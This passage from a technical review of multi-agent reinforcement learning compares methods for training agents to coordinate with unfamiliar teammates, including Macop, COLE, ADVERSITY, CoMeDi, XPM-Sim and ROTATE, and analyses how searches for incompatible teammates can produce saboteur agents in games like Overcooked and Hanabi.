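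Another problem is that the test pool, which combined all the methods' teammates, probably contained more of Macop's than of any other method's. If the pool took one run from each method, Macop would have supplied 28 teammate groups in Predator-Prey, and the three fixed populations only 18 in total. In StarCraft, Macop generates two groups per round instead of four, so it may have supplied as few as six. Its lead over TrajeDi also disappeared there, with scores of 1.26 against 1.25 in one scenario and 1.56 against 1.57 in the other. That fits a bias in the pool, though training with fewer teammates may also have helped Macop less.

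The pool has some value as a test, because if Macop finds a convention that the other methods miss, their low scores with partners that use it reveal a real gap in their training. But testing how well Macop's ego agent copes with conventions that Macop misses would require partners that none of the compared methods produced.

### Does the agent remember its earlier teammates?

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues measured forgetting directly by training four kinds of ego agent on one fixed sequence of teammates from all the methods. The four used Macop, fine-tuning, and two standard methods for learning in sequence, EWC and CLEAR. EWC estimates how important each weight was for the previous teammate and penalises changes to the important ones most. CLEAR stores recorded episodes with earlier teammates and mixes them into later training.

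The measure is backward transfer, which is the agent's return with an earlier teammate after later training minus its return just after learning to work with that teammate, averaged over all earlier teammates. A negative value means the agent has forgotten something. Returns are in each game's own units, so the columns cannot be compared.

| Method | Foraging, four pieces of food | Predator-Prey, three prey | Three landmarks | StarCraft, two marines |
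|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macop | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| CLEAR | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| EWC | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −1.02 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.31 | −1.24 |

Macop forgot almost nothing in any of the four games. CLEAR came close in two, and EWC was only slightly better than fine-tuning in most games. Macop's small positive values are possible because a head trained later may happen to suit an earlier teammate better.

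Macop's penalty on changing the shared part could well slow learning with new teammates. Yuan and colleagues also measured forward transfer, which compares the agent's return with each new teammate to the return of a fresh network trained on the same teammate. Macop had the lowest value of the four methods in Predator-Prey (−0.16, against −0.05 for each of the others) and scored well below fine-tuning in StarCraft (0.07 against 0.33). The results varied so much between runs that neither difference is certain.

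Both the heads and the penalty seem to be necessary. The single-head version kept the penalty and gained only 8.92%. The version that kept the heads but dropped the penalty scored lowest in the previous section's comparisons.

Another research group found the same dependence in Overcooked. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn tasks in sequence, an ego agent adapted to eight partners in turn, with 100 million steps for each. With plain fine-tuning, it forgot much of what it had learned each time the partner changed, and it barely delivered any soup in Coordination Ring. Separate heads did not help this agent, but they did help agents trained with EWC or a similar method, both of which protect the shared part of the network. EWC prevented much more forgetting here than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The reason isn't clear, because the two tests used different games, learning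 algorithms and lengths of training.

### COLE keeps earlier strategies as partners

An agent can also avoid forgetting by training with its earlier partners again. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces COLE, a method that does this. In each generation, COLE trains the latest strategy further and adds the result to a population of up to 50 strategies, which serve as partners for the next generation. When the population is full, COLE deletes one of the ten oldest members at random. The finished agent has one policy and needs no trial episodes, so its tests are zero-shot. COLE's partners are earlier versions of the strategy it is training, so it does not search for unfamiliar conventions as Macop does.

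COLE responds to a problem that Li and colleagues call cooperative incompatibility. Methods such as MEP raise the ego agent's average return over a population, and that average can go up while some members still do better with older strategies than with the new one. To detect this, Li and colleagues draw a graph in which every strategy is a point and every connection carries the return that two strategies earn together. They then keep only one arrow from each strategy, pointing to the other strategy with which it earns most. Here is an invented example with four strategies, trained in the order A, B, C, D:

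| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 10 | – | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | – | 3 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 3 | – |

When C joined, it averaged 4 with its predecessors. D averages 5 with its own, so training appears to be making progress. But A's arrow points to B, and the arrows of B, C and D all point to A. Nobody does best with D. Li and colleagues express this as a score called preference centrality:

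η = 1 − (arrows pointing to the strategy) / (n − 1)

η is 0 for A, which every other strategy prefers, and 1 for D. By the paper's definition, a learning method has a cooperative incompatibility problem whenever its newest strategy has an η above 0.

That is a demanding standard, and it can mislead because the score depends only on which partner does best with each agent, regardless of the margin. Suppose a population consists of two pairs of specialists, who earn 10 with their own partner and nothing with anyone else. A newcomer who earns 9 with all four would be an excellent partner for a stranger, but its η is 1 because each specialist still does best with its own partner.

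Li and colleagues applied the analysis to an MEP run in Overcooked. The average reward kept rising, but after a period of training, more of the strategies did better with certain earlier versions of the agent than with the new ones. The new versions may still have suited some strategies, but the result shows that an average can hide a loss with particular partners, so forgetting can go unnoticed.

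### Choosing partners with the Shapley value

To correct such losses, COLE practises more with strategies that cooperate badly with the rest. It finds them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member contributes. If members join the group one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the average change in the group's value when it joins, taken over all possible orders of joining.

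COLE takes the value of a group to be the average return over all pairings within it, giving more weight to strategies that few others do well with. Suppose, leaving out those weights, that strategies A and B earn 10 with each other and with their own copies, while C earns 10 with its own copy and nothing with A or B. Each strategy alone is worth 10. Adding C to A lowers the average to 5, and adding it to A and B lowers it to 5.56. COLE credits each strategy with the average change in value it makes when it joins the group, taken over the six orders in which the three can join. A and B get 2.69 each and C gets 0.19. COLE converts these into shares of the total, subtracts each share from 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. C then becomes the partner in 48% of games, and A and B in 26% each.

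The conversion favors difficult partners much less in a large population. If 49 of 50 strategies cooperate perfectly with one another and the last cooperates only with a copy of itself, the same calculation gives that last strategy about 2.2% of games and each of the others 2.0%. COLE also adds a bonus for partners it has rarely used. The printed algorithm lists the size of a "negative population" as an input but never uses it, so the actual program may concentrate on difficult partners in a way the paper doesn't describe.

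Li and colleagues preferred a version that combines practice with difficult partners and self-play, which makes up a quarter of the games. A version without self-play did better in two kitchens with a model that imitates human play, but it scored much lower with a copy of itself. In one recorded game with a skilled partner, it blocked the way to the pots for about 11 seconds because both cooks were trying to fetch the soup.

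Li and colleagues also prove that COLE converges to a strategy that all the others prefer. The proof assumes that each new strategy ranks among the k most preferred in the population, which no training procedure can guarantee.

### How did COLE perform?

When paired with the imitation model, COLE scored higher than self-play, agents trained together, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP in all five usual Overcooked kitchens. Li and colleagues also paired each agent with the agents from the other methods, as stand-ins for skilled, unfamiliar partners. The average rewards per one-minute game were as follows.

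| Kitchen | COLE | Best of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 212.8 | 209.8 (agents trained together) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 178.8 | 179.8 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | 166.3 | 158.8 (agents trained together) |
| Forced Coordination | 86.4 | 70.3 (agents trained together) |
| Counter Circuit | 105.8 | 76.7 (MEP) |

COLE's lead is large only in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the averages have no margins of error. As in the Macop study, the test partners came from the methods being compared, but here no agent was scored with a copy of itself.

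*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, tests whether the Shapley value improves results enough to justify the considerable computation it requires. It replaces the Shapley value with a simpler solver that adds up each strategy's weighted returns with the population. With the imitation model, the Shapley version scored 128.8 against the simpler solver's 98.4 in Coordination Ring, 46.4 against 24.4 in Forced Coordination and 82.0 against 57.6 in Counter Circuit. The simpler solver did slightly better in Asymmetric Advantages.

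The extended version also includes a study with 130 students. Li and colleagues excluded another 18, mainly for incomplete answers or for giving every item the lowest score. Each student played with two agents in all five kitchens without knowing which was which. One was always COLE, and the other came from one of the four rival methods. The students then rated which agent they preferred, and Li and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE. The average was 0.88 against self-play, 0.85 against Fictitious Co-Play, 0.70 against agents trained together and 0.68 against MEP.

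MEP came out slightly ahead in Coordination Ring, both in reward and in the students' ratings. Li and colleagues found in the recordings that the MEP agent always walked anticlockwise, so people soon learned to keep out of its way. COLE varied its route with the situation and got into more conflicts. Zhao and colleagues' own MEP agent, which was trained separately, had used both directions. With a partner as adaptable as a person, an agent that sticks to one habit can evidently do as well as one that tries to adapt.

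## When does the search for incompatible teammates produce saboteurs?

A teammate may earn little with the ego agent because it follows another convention or because it spoils the game. A one-step game separates the two cases. The ego agent picks A or B, its teammate picks C, D or E, and both receive the same reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the ego agent always plays A. A search that only minimises the ego agent's return picks a teammate who plays E. Training with that teammate teaches the ego agent nothing, because A and B both earn −1. A teammate who plays D also does badly with this ego agent, but the ego agent can fix that by switching to B. Playing E is sabotage because it lowers the team's return and no partner can make up the loss.

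Lauffer, Shah and colleagues use a game of this form in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). In their game too, E loses the team a point whatever the ego agent does, and D is the best reply to B. They point out that a player trained to lower the ego agent's return plays sensibly in a competitive game but acts against its own interest in a cooperative one. To prevent this, they allow only teammates who are a best response to some partner, which excludes E but not D.

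LIPO and Macop both reward self-play return, which is enough to exclude E. With Macop's weight of 0.1 on incompatibility, and ignoring its diversity term, D scores 1, C scores 0.9 and E scores −0.9. E would beat D only if the weight exceeded 2.

### Sabotage reserved for strangers

In a longer game, a teammate can cooperate with its own partner and sabotage everyone else. Suppose each player first presses a left or right button in view of the other, and the press earns no reward. A teammate could press left, then play D if its partner also pressed left and E if not. Its own partner learns to press left and play B, so they earn 1 together. An ego agent that presses right and plays A gets −1.

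| Teammate | Return with its own partner | Return with the ego agent | Score with a weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays C | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always plays D | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always plays E | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Plays D after the left button, otherwise E | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |

The saboteur has the highest score, and Macop's selection would not remove it. If Macop had to select two of these four teammates, it would first remove the one that always plays E, then the one that always plays C. It would keep the saboteur because the saboteur earns as much with its own partner as any teammate can.

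It doesn't need a new convention. If it played C instead of D after the left button, it would follow a convention the ego agent has already learned and still score 1.1. A method that measures variety by low cross-play returns would count it as a discovery.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* calls such a signal a handshake and gives an example from Overcooked. One cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start. Its intended partner picks the plate up, while a stranger keeps fetching onions. If nobody picks up the plate, the first cook sabotages the rest of the game. The signal takes only a few steps out of hundreds, so it hardly lowers the return with the intended partner.

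Training finds such behaviour easily because self-play leaves much of a policy undetermined. A cook whose partner always picks up the plate never sees what happens when the plate stays put, so self-play neither rewards nor punishes anything the cook does there. The cross-play penalty then shapes the cook's behaviour in those situations and rewards it for doing as much damage as possible. The cook can tell the two kinds of partner apart without a deliberate signal, using any difference in the situations they produce, and such a difference may appear by the second step of the game. Only a teammate that cannot observe its partner at all is unable to do this.

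An ego agent can learn little from a saboteur beyond the password, the sequence of actions that makes the saboteur cooperate. Rahman and colleagues warn that the ego agent earns a high return only if it happens to take the same actions as the intended partner while exploring. If the password were a particular sequence of five moves in a game with six actions, an agent that moved at random would hit on it once in 7,776 attempts on average. Once the ego agent had learned it, the next generation of teammates could adopt another. In Macop, this would keep the stopping ratio low and prolong the search without adding any useful convention.

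### Saboteurs in Hanabi

Sabotage is unusually easy to measure in Hanabi because hints sometimes prove that a card is unplayable. A team that plays such a card anyway loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of 0. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) counted how often agents played cards they knew were unplayable.

The researchers started from four existing agents with different styles and trained new agents to be incompatible with each. In the plain version, a simplified form of LIPO, a new agent played three quarters of its games with a copy of itself for the usual reward, and the rest with the existing agent with the reward reversed. Their own method, ADVERSITY, is designed to make these two situations indistinguishable. Each result is an average of three training runs.

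| Existing agent | Score with it, plain version | Score with it, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, plain version | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, prefers hints about numbers | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot, prefers hints about colours | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot, imitates human games | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL, avoids private codes | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

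The agents from both versions scored about 24 of 25 points with their own copies, so a filter on self-play return would have passed them all. The count for Color Bot is probably too low. A colour hint seldom proves that a card is unplayable, and the agent trained against Color Bot played cards it had no hints about, which is a terrible move but doesn't meet the definition of sabotage. For comparison, the OBL agents made 0.057 such plays per game with their own copies, through mistakes or risky bets.

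The plain agents also sabotaged games with the three existing agents they had not trained against, on average 1.57 times per game. One plain agent trained against Rank Bot scored about 1 point or less with all four existing agents. Its ADVERSITY counterpart scored 2.2 with Rank Bot but 19.8 with Color Bot and 20.6 with OBL. A real difference in conventions should produce this pattern, causing trouble with some partners and little with others. ADVERSITY agents trained against Rank Bot consistently used colours to point out playable cards.

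### Redrawing the hidden cards

ADVERSITY relies on the fact that players cannot see their own hands. The hints and plays so far are compatible with many possible hands, and how likely each hand is depends on who made those moves. At every turn, the method goes through the following steps:

1. The new agent chooses an action from what it has seen so far.
2. A random draw decides whether its partner for this turn is the existing agent or its own copy.
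3. A learned model draws a possible set of hidden cards. If the partner is the existing agent, the model assumes that this agent made all the earlier moves. Otherwise it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent did.
4. The chosen action and the partner's reply are simulated with those cards, and the resulting points count against the new agent if the partner is the existing agent, and for it otherwise.
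5. The real game continues with the real cards.

The new agent has to act before the draw, so it can't tell from the game's history whether points are about to count for or against it. Losing on purpose would hurt it badly in the more common case, when points count for it. The method also limits private codes. The first version of the new agent learns as if random players had made all earlier moves, so a hint can convey only its literal meaning. Later versions build on this one, and the share of turns with the existing agent falls from 25% to zero over seven versions.

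ADVERSITY takes a lot of computation. Cui and colleagues ran 6,400 games in parallel to train a single policy, and they name the computation required as the main obstacle to building a large population. The method also requires players who take turns and see each other's actions, and hidden information that it can redraw. In the usual version of Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information to redraw.

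### Mixed play

CoMeDi was designed for such games. It trains conventions one at a time, and each new one maximises

J_SP − α × J_XP + β × J_M

J_XP is the new policy's return with whichever earlier convention it currently works with best. J_M is its return in mixed play. Until a random moment in each mixed-play episode, each player's action at every step comes at random from either the new policy or the earlier one. After that, both players follow the new policy, and only the return from this second part counts.

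In the kitchen with the plate, the cook may now find the plate untouched even though it will be with its own partner for the rest of the episode. Sabotage would then lower J_M, so the cook has an incentive to keep working.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* tests this in Balance Beam, a two-step game on a line with five positions. Both players must move one or two positions at each step, and they do best by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so no sensible player would do it. The first convention came from ordinary self-play. The table shows the second convention that resulted from different values of β.

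| β | Return with its own copy (maximum 2) | Return with the first convention | Games with a step off the line | Games with a perfect score together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

(The last two columns refer to games with the first convention.)

Without mixed play, the agent lost almost a fifth of its possible return when paired with its own copy. The loss would be much harder to notice in a long game, where a signal takes up a smaller share of the steps. A modest weight on mixed play eliminated the steps off the line, and β = 0.5 also gave a perfect return in self-play. At β = 1, the new convention was the same as the first in about a quarter of the games, so too much mixed play reduces variety.

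Mixed play penalizes sabotage but doesn't rule it out. Suppose sabotage in a certain situation lowers the remaining return by one point with any partner. It then gains α each time the situation arises in cross-play and loses β each time it arises in the counted part of mixed play. If the situation is common enough in cross-play and rare enough in mixed play, the gains outweigh the losses.

Long tasks can produce such situations. Mixed play retraces a cross-play episode only if it draws one player's actions from the new policy and the other's from the earlier one at every step. For a given assignment of policies to players, the chance of drawing the right policies at ten successive steps is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The real chance is higher wherever the policies agree on an action or several routes lead to the same situation, but much of what happens late in cross-play may never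 come up in mixed play. A signal that loses no reward and can be repeated at every step also defeats the method, because the teammate's own partner gives it again as soon as the second part begins.

### Simulating self-play from cross-play states

A more direct approach is to start self-play from states reached in cross-play. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) does this with a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and both players' actions. The paper's method, XPM-Sim, stores states from real self-play and cross-play episodes. It simulates self-play from both kinds of state and trains the agent to maximise the return. It also simulates cross-play from the stored cross-play states and trains the agent to minimise the return. Every stored cross-play state can therefore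 start a game with the agent's own partner, whereas CoMeDi's mixed play provides one such starting point per episode.

To measure sabotage, Loo and colleagues added a square boundary to the landmark game from the LIPO experiments. An episode ends early if either player crosses it. They trained eight agents with each method and paired each agent with those before it. The figures are the share of episodes that ended because a player crossed the boundary.

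| Method | Average over eight agents | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 59% | Every agent after the first, including all episodes of the second and third |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 17.5% for the seventh agent, 57% for the eighth |
| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 9% for the seventh agent |

(The first agent has no predecessors and counts as zero.)

CoMeDi's saboteurs appeared late in the population, perhaps because there are only four landmarks. Once earlier agents have settled on all four, a new agent can hardly find another meeting place, and sabotage is one of the few ways left to lower its cross-play return. A larger population may therefore contain more saboteurs, even if none of its first few members are.

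The comparison may be unfair to CoMeDi. Loo and colleagues set β to 0.25, while CoMeDi's designers recommend starting at about 1, and XPM-Sim had the game's exact equations instead of a learned model. The measure also detects only one kind of sabotage. It would miss an agent that stayed inside the boundary but kept running away from strangers.

Loo and colleagues treat the rules of Overcooked as unknown and learn the model from experience, a method they call XPM-WM. Once the model exists, each further agent needs much less real play, and the total grows in proportion to the population instead of faster. In Cramped Room, the smallest of the five usual kitchens, XPM-WM agents delivered 10.23 dishes with their own copies and 0.43 with other members of the population. Loo and colleagues take such gaps as evidence of diversity. But in the experiment by Gessler and colleagues, ordinary self-play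 agents did almost as well with each other in this kitchen as with their own copies, so a near-zero score there might come from sabotage, which Loo and colleagues did not measure in Overcooked.

### Why hiding the partner's identity is not enough

Lauffer and colleagues looked more closely at CoMeDi in Cramped Room. Its agents earned 220 with their own copies but 2 with each other, hardly more than the 1.25 earned by agents without any protection against sabotage. Recordings showed that the scores were low because both kinds of agents, when paired with a stranger, stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. Agents trained with the restriction to sensible teammates earned 240 both with their own copies and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen offers few conventions that really conflict.

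A low score in Cramped Room does not prove sabotage, however. Lauffer and colleagues also searched for a sensible partner that a finished self-play agent could not handle, and the agent earned 4.6 with the partner they found, instead of 240. The agent expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise, and this partner went anticlockwise. Recordings of the CoMeDi agents show that they were saboteurs, which their scores alone could not establish.

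CoMeDi also failed in STORM, a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward for matching colours. It drove the cross-play return to zero, although agents trained with the restriction learned incompatible conventions that still earned something together. Lauffer and colleagues then changed the game so that both agents lost 0.1 points for every step either spent in the top-left square. CoMeDi agents soon learned to incur large losses there when paired with unfamiliar partners.

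The explanation Lauffer and colleagues offer is that sabotage doesn't always depend on recognising the partner. They illustrate this with another one-step game (the column labels here are new, to avoid confusion with the first game):

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two conventions earn the full reward, A with X and B with Z, and mixing them earns nothing. Y is worse than X whatever the other player does. Suppose an earlier pair plays B with Z, and a new pair plays A and must choose between X and Y. Choosing Y lowers the new pair's own return by 0.1, but the earlier pair's B player now loses a point when matched with the new pair's Y player, instead of earning nothing. If the two mismatched pairings count equally, the average cross-play return falls by 0.5.

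With CoMeDi's recommended weights, α = 0.5 and β = 1, that drop is worth 0.25. The loss is 0.1 in self-play and, if mixed play counts as extra self-play here, another 0.1 in mixed play. The total loss is smaller than the gain, so Y is the better choice. Because the game has only one move, the players have observed nothing about each other, and neither mixed play nor redrawn cards can hide anything that matters. Lauffer and colleagues therefore expect ADVERSITY to fail here too, though their experiments on sabotage in larger games tested only CoMeDi. A β above 1.5 would make X the better choice again, but only by penalizing a loss in self-play more heavily.

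### Does sabotage in training harm the ego agent?

The CoMeDi study with people suggests that mixed play produces better partners for humans. Twenty-five participants played 40-second games with four agents. Two of the agents had each learned from a population of eight conventions, and the two populations differed only in whether training included mixed play. In Coordination Ring, participants averaged 3.68 dishes with the agent from the mixed-play population and 2.48 with the agent from the other population (p < .001). They averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

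Less sabotage may be only part of the reason. The conventions trained with mixed play also delivered more dishes when paired with their own copies, between 4.92 and 5.99 compared with 2.75 to 4.56 without it. Mixed play gives agents practice from unusual positions, much like the saved states that helped ordinary self-play agents in the same kitchen, so it could have improved the ego agent's partners even if none had been a saboteur.

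Loo and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained ego agents with populations from LIPO, CoMeDi and XPM-WM and tested them in five kitchens with new agents from all three methods. The ego agents trained with LIPO averaged 5.66 dishes, compared with 5.11 for CoMeDi and 5.80 for XPM-WM. In a study with 40 people, the three ego agents scored about the same. LIPO had produced by far the most saboteurs in the boundary task, yet its population was no worse for training than CoMeDi's. Either sabotage was less of a problem for these ego agents than the theory suggests, or all three populations contained enough of it to hide the difference.

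## How can teammates be made difficult and still competent?

A search for teammates that get low returns with the ego agent tends to find saboteurs unless something rules them out. Three methods from 2025 use an adversary to choose the ego agent's teammates but restrict its choice. ROTATE adds a bonus for competence. Rational Policy Gradient allows only teammates that are a best response to some partner. The third takes all its teammates from a model trained on cooperative play.

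### Cooperative regret

Like Macop, ROTATE alternates between creating teammates for a frozen ego agent and training the ego agent with them. Wang and colleagues guide the search by cooperative regret, which is what a teammate earns with its best response minus what it earns with the ego agent:

CR(ego, π) = J(BR(π), π) − J(ego, π)

For a fixed set of partners, the ego agent cannot change the first term, so lowering its average regret is the same as raising its average return. For the adversary, however, raising regret differs from lowering return. A teammate with whom every agent fails lowers the ego agent's return but causes no regret, because even the best response to that teammate does badly.

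The ego agent tries to minimise the largest regret that any competent teammate could cause, but it often cannot reduce this to zero. In the one-step game from the previous section, for example, it should play A with a teammate who plays C and B with one who plays D, but it must choose before seeing the teammate's action.

Regret rules out the teammate who plays E in that game, but it doesn't rule out every incompetent teammate. Suppose the teammate has a fourth choice, F, which is bad with either partner and worse with one of them:

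| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If the ego agent always plays A, the teammates compare as follows.

| Teammate plays | Return with best response | Return with ego agent | Regret | Regret plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | λ |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 | −λ |
| F | −1 | −3 | 2 | 2 − λ |

Selecting teammates by regret alone gives F. The ego agent could learn to lose 1 point with F instead of 3, but no competent partner would play F. The last column adds Wang and colleagues' remedy, a bonus of λ times the teammate's return with its best response. D then scores higher than F when λ exceeds 0.5.

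### How large must the bonus be?

Wang and colleagues prove a general rule. Let Rmax be the highest return that any teammate can earn with its best response, and Rmin the lowest that any teammate can earn with the current ego agent. A teammate that maximises regret plus bonus will earn at least K with its best response if

λ ≥ (K − Rmin) / (Rmax − K)

The proof compares the chosen teammate with the most competent one. Regret is never negative, so the most competent teammate scores at least λRmax. Suppose the chosen teammate earns S with its best response and X with the ego agent. Its score is (1 + λ)S − X, which must be at least λRmax, and X is at least Rmin. Therefore

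S ≥ (λRmax + Rmin) / (1 + λ)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at least K gives the rule.

In the game with F, Rmax is 1 and Rmin is −3. To guarantee a return of at least 0, the rule requires λ ≥ 3, although anything above 0.5 is enough here. The condition is sufficient but not necessary because the proof allows for a worse game, in which the most competent teammates would cause no regret and some teammate would earn −3 with the ego agent but almost 0 with its best response. The required bonus grows quickly as K approaches Rmax, reaching 39 at K = 0.9.

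A large bonus can select a teammate from which the ego agent learns nothing. In another game from the ROTATE paper, one of the teammate's two actions gives a reward of 5 whatever the ego agent does. The other gives 1 if the ego agent plays A and nothing if it plays B. Wang and colleagues use the game to show that maximising regret can select a poor teammate, one that takes the second action. But if the ego agent plays B, it can learn only from that poor teammate, and any λ above 0.25 selects the teammate that takes the first action.

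### From the first state to every state

So far, this is close to what Macop does. Dividing ROTATE's score by 1 + λ gives the return with the best response minus 1/(1 + λ) times the return with the ego agent. If we leave out Macop's diversity term, its weight of 0.1 on incompatibility therefore corresponds to λ = 9.

The bonus also does not filter out a teammate who sabotages only strangers. In the version of the game with buttons, the saboteur plays D if its partner has pressed the left button and E otherwise. The ego agent presses the right button and plays A. The saboteur's regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, while a teammate who always plays D has a regret of 1. Both earn 1 with their best response, so they get the same bonus, and the saboteur scores higher for any value of λ.

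ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence at every state the teammate visits. Let V(s) be the most that any partner can earn with the teammate from state s onwards, and CR(s) the regret from there. The teammate maximises

E_XP[CR(s)] + E_SP[CR(s)] + λ₁ × E_XP[V(s)] + λ₂ × E_SP[V(s)]

E_XP averages over the states the teammate reaches with the ego agent, and E_SP averages over the states it reaches with its best response. Each episode of the button game has two states that matter, the start and the moment after the partner presses a button.

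| State | V, always D | V, saboteur | Regret, always D | Regret, saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After the right button (ego agent) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the left button (best response) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both states of an episode count equally, the honest teammate, who always plays D, scores 2 + λ₁ + λ₂ and the saboteur scores 2.5 + λ₂, so the honest teammate scores higher only when λ₁ exceeds 0.5. Measuring regret at every state is therefore not enough without the λ₁ bonus, which applies to states reached with the ego agent. If the saboteur could play F instead of E after the right button, λ₁ would have to exceed 3.5.

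Wang and colleagues prove a second bound for this objective. It guarantees a minimum for the average of V over the states the teammate visits, and this minimum rises with λ₁ + λ₂. Because the bound applies only to the average, a teammate could still ruin the game in some rarely visited states.

### One round of ROTATE

Each round goes through the following steps:

1. ROTATE freezes the ego agent and creates a new teammate and a partner for it, both with random network weights.
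2. The teammate plays some games with its partner and some with the ego agent, all from the normal start.
3. It then plays further games from states sampled in step 2. States from games with the ego agent become starting points for games with the partner, and the other way round.
4. The partner learns to raise the return in all its games. The teammate learns to raise the return with its partner and lower it with the ego agent. The bonuses give extra weight to the teammate's games with its partner.
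5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the teammate joins a buffer that holds all earlier teammates.
6. The ego agent trains with teammates from the buffer, each chosen with equal probability.

Step 3 removes the incentive for secret signals, because the teammate may be paired with either player in any situation. This step requires a game that can start from any state. If the game cannot, the teammate can begin with one player and switch to the other at a random moment, as in CoMeDi's mixed play.

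Random starting weights avoid Macop's dependence on earlier teammates, but every round then takes a lot of computation. The ego agent has a single policy that takes in everything it has seen so far in the episode, so it can adapt to a partner without trial games. MEP practises more with the hardest teammates, but Wang and colleagues decided against this because training cannot remove the regret that comes from conflicting conventions.

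### Does ROTATE remove the saboteurs?

Wang and colleagues first tried ROTATE in a five-step game with three actions. Two players earn 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if their choices don't match. If either chooses S, both lose 1 point and the game ends. Teammates trained on plain regret from the start chose S with near certainty in over a third of the 341 situations that can arise before the game ends. ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

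When the bonus applied only to returns from the start, the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21 at λ = 5. With regret at every state, λ₁ = 3 alone reduced it to zero, while λ₂ = 5 alone left it at 0.08. This agrees with the button example, where only λ₁ helped.

The researchers watched the teammates play in Counter Circuit and found seven recognisable conventions, such as passing onions across the counter or always carrying them clockwise. They saw no blocking or hoarding. They also looked for secret signals by replacing some of the partner's actions with random ones, because a saboteur that waits for a signal should start sabotaging its partner when the signal fails.

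| Share of random actions | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return in Counter Circuit | 140.6 | 140.4 | 136.0 | 102.3 | 16.3 |

The result at 10% is better evidence than the smooth decline that Wang and colleagues point to, because an average over many teammates would be smooth even if a few were saboteurs. If every teammate required a particular move at a particular step, the partner would miss it in about 8% of games, but the return fell by only 0.1%. This test would not detect a signal that the partner can repeat until it works.

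Two of the 30 teammates in Level-Based Foraging did nothing. The competence bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a teammate that maximises the objective, and training can fail to find one.

The regret estimates are also rough, because the partner that stands in for the best response learns along with the teammate. Wang and colleagues trained separate partners for five Counter Circuit teammates, with twice as much training. These earned between 29.1 points less and 23.4 points more than the originals. The average difference was close to zero, but the regret guiding the search in this kitchen peaks at only 25 to 50 points, so the errors for single teammates can be nearly as large as the regret itself. In Asymmetric Advantages, the measured regret stayed negative in later rounds. True regret can't be negative, so the ego agent must have done better with the teammates than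 their own partners did.

### ROTATE with unseen partners

The main comparison covered Level-Based Foraging and the five usual Overcooked kitchens. For each, Wang and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 test partners from ordinary reinforcement learning, BRDiv and hand-written scripts. The six rival methods were FCP, BRDiv, CoMeDi, COLE, PAIRED and Minimax Return. PAIRED originally designed training environments that cause high regret, and here it designs teammates that do so. Minimax Return runs ROTATE's loop with teammates that simply minimise the ego agent's return. Each method had the same amount of play and six training runs.

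The average returns below are percentages of food collected in foraging and points in Overcooked. The last two columns give the score with the worst test partner, where 1 is the estimated best possible return with that partner.

| Task | ROTATE | Best rival | ROTATE, worst partner | Best rival, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 (CoMeDi) | 0.79 | 0.78 (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 (CoMeDi) | 0.34 | 0.28 (Minimax Return) |
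| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 (Minimax Return) | 0.56 | 0.64 (Minimax Return) |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 (PAIRED) | 0.39 | 0.38 (PAIRED) |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 (CoMeDi) | 0.42 | 0.33 (PAIRED) |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 (CoMeDi) | 0.47 | 0.43 (BRDiv) |

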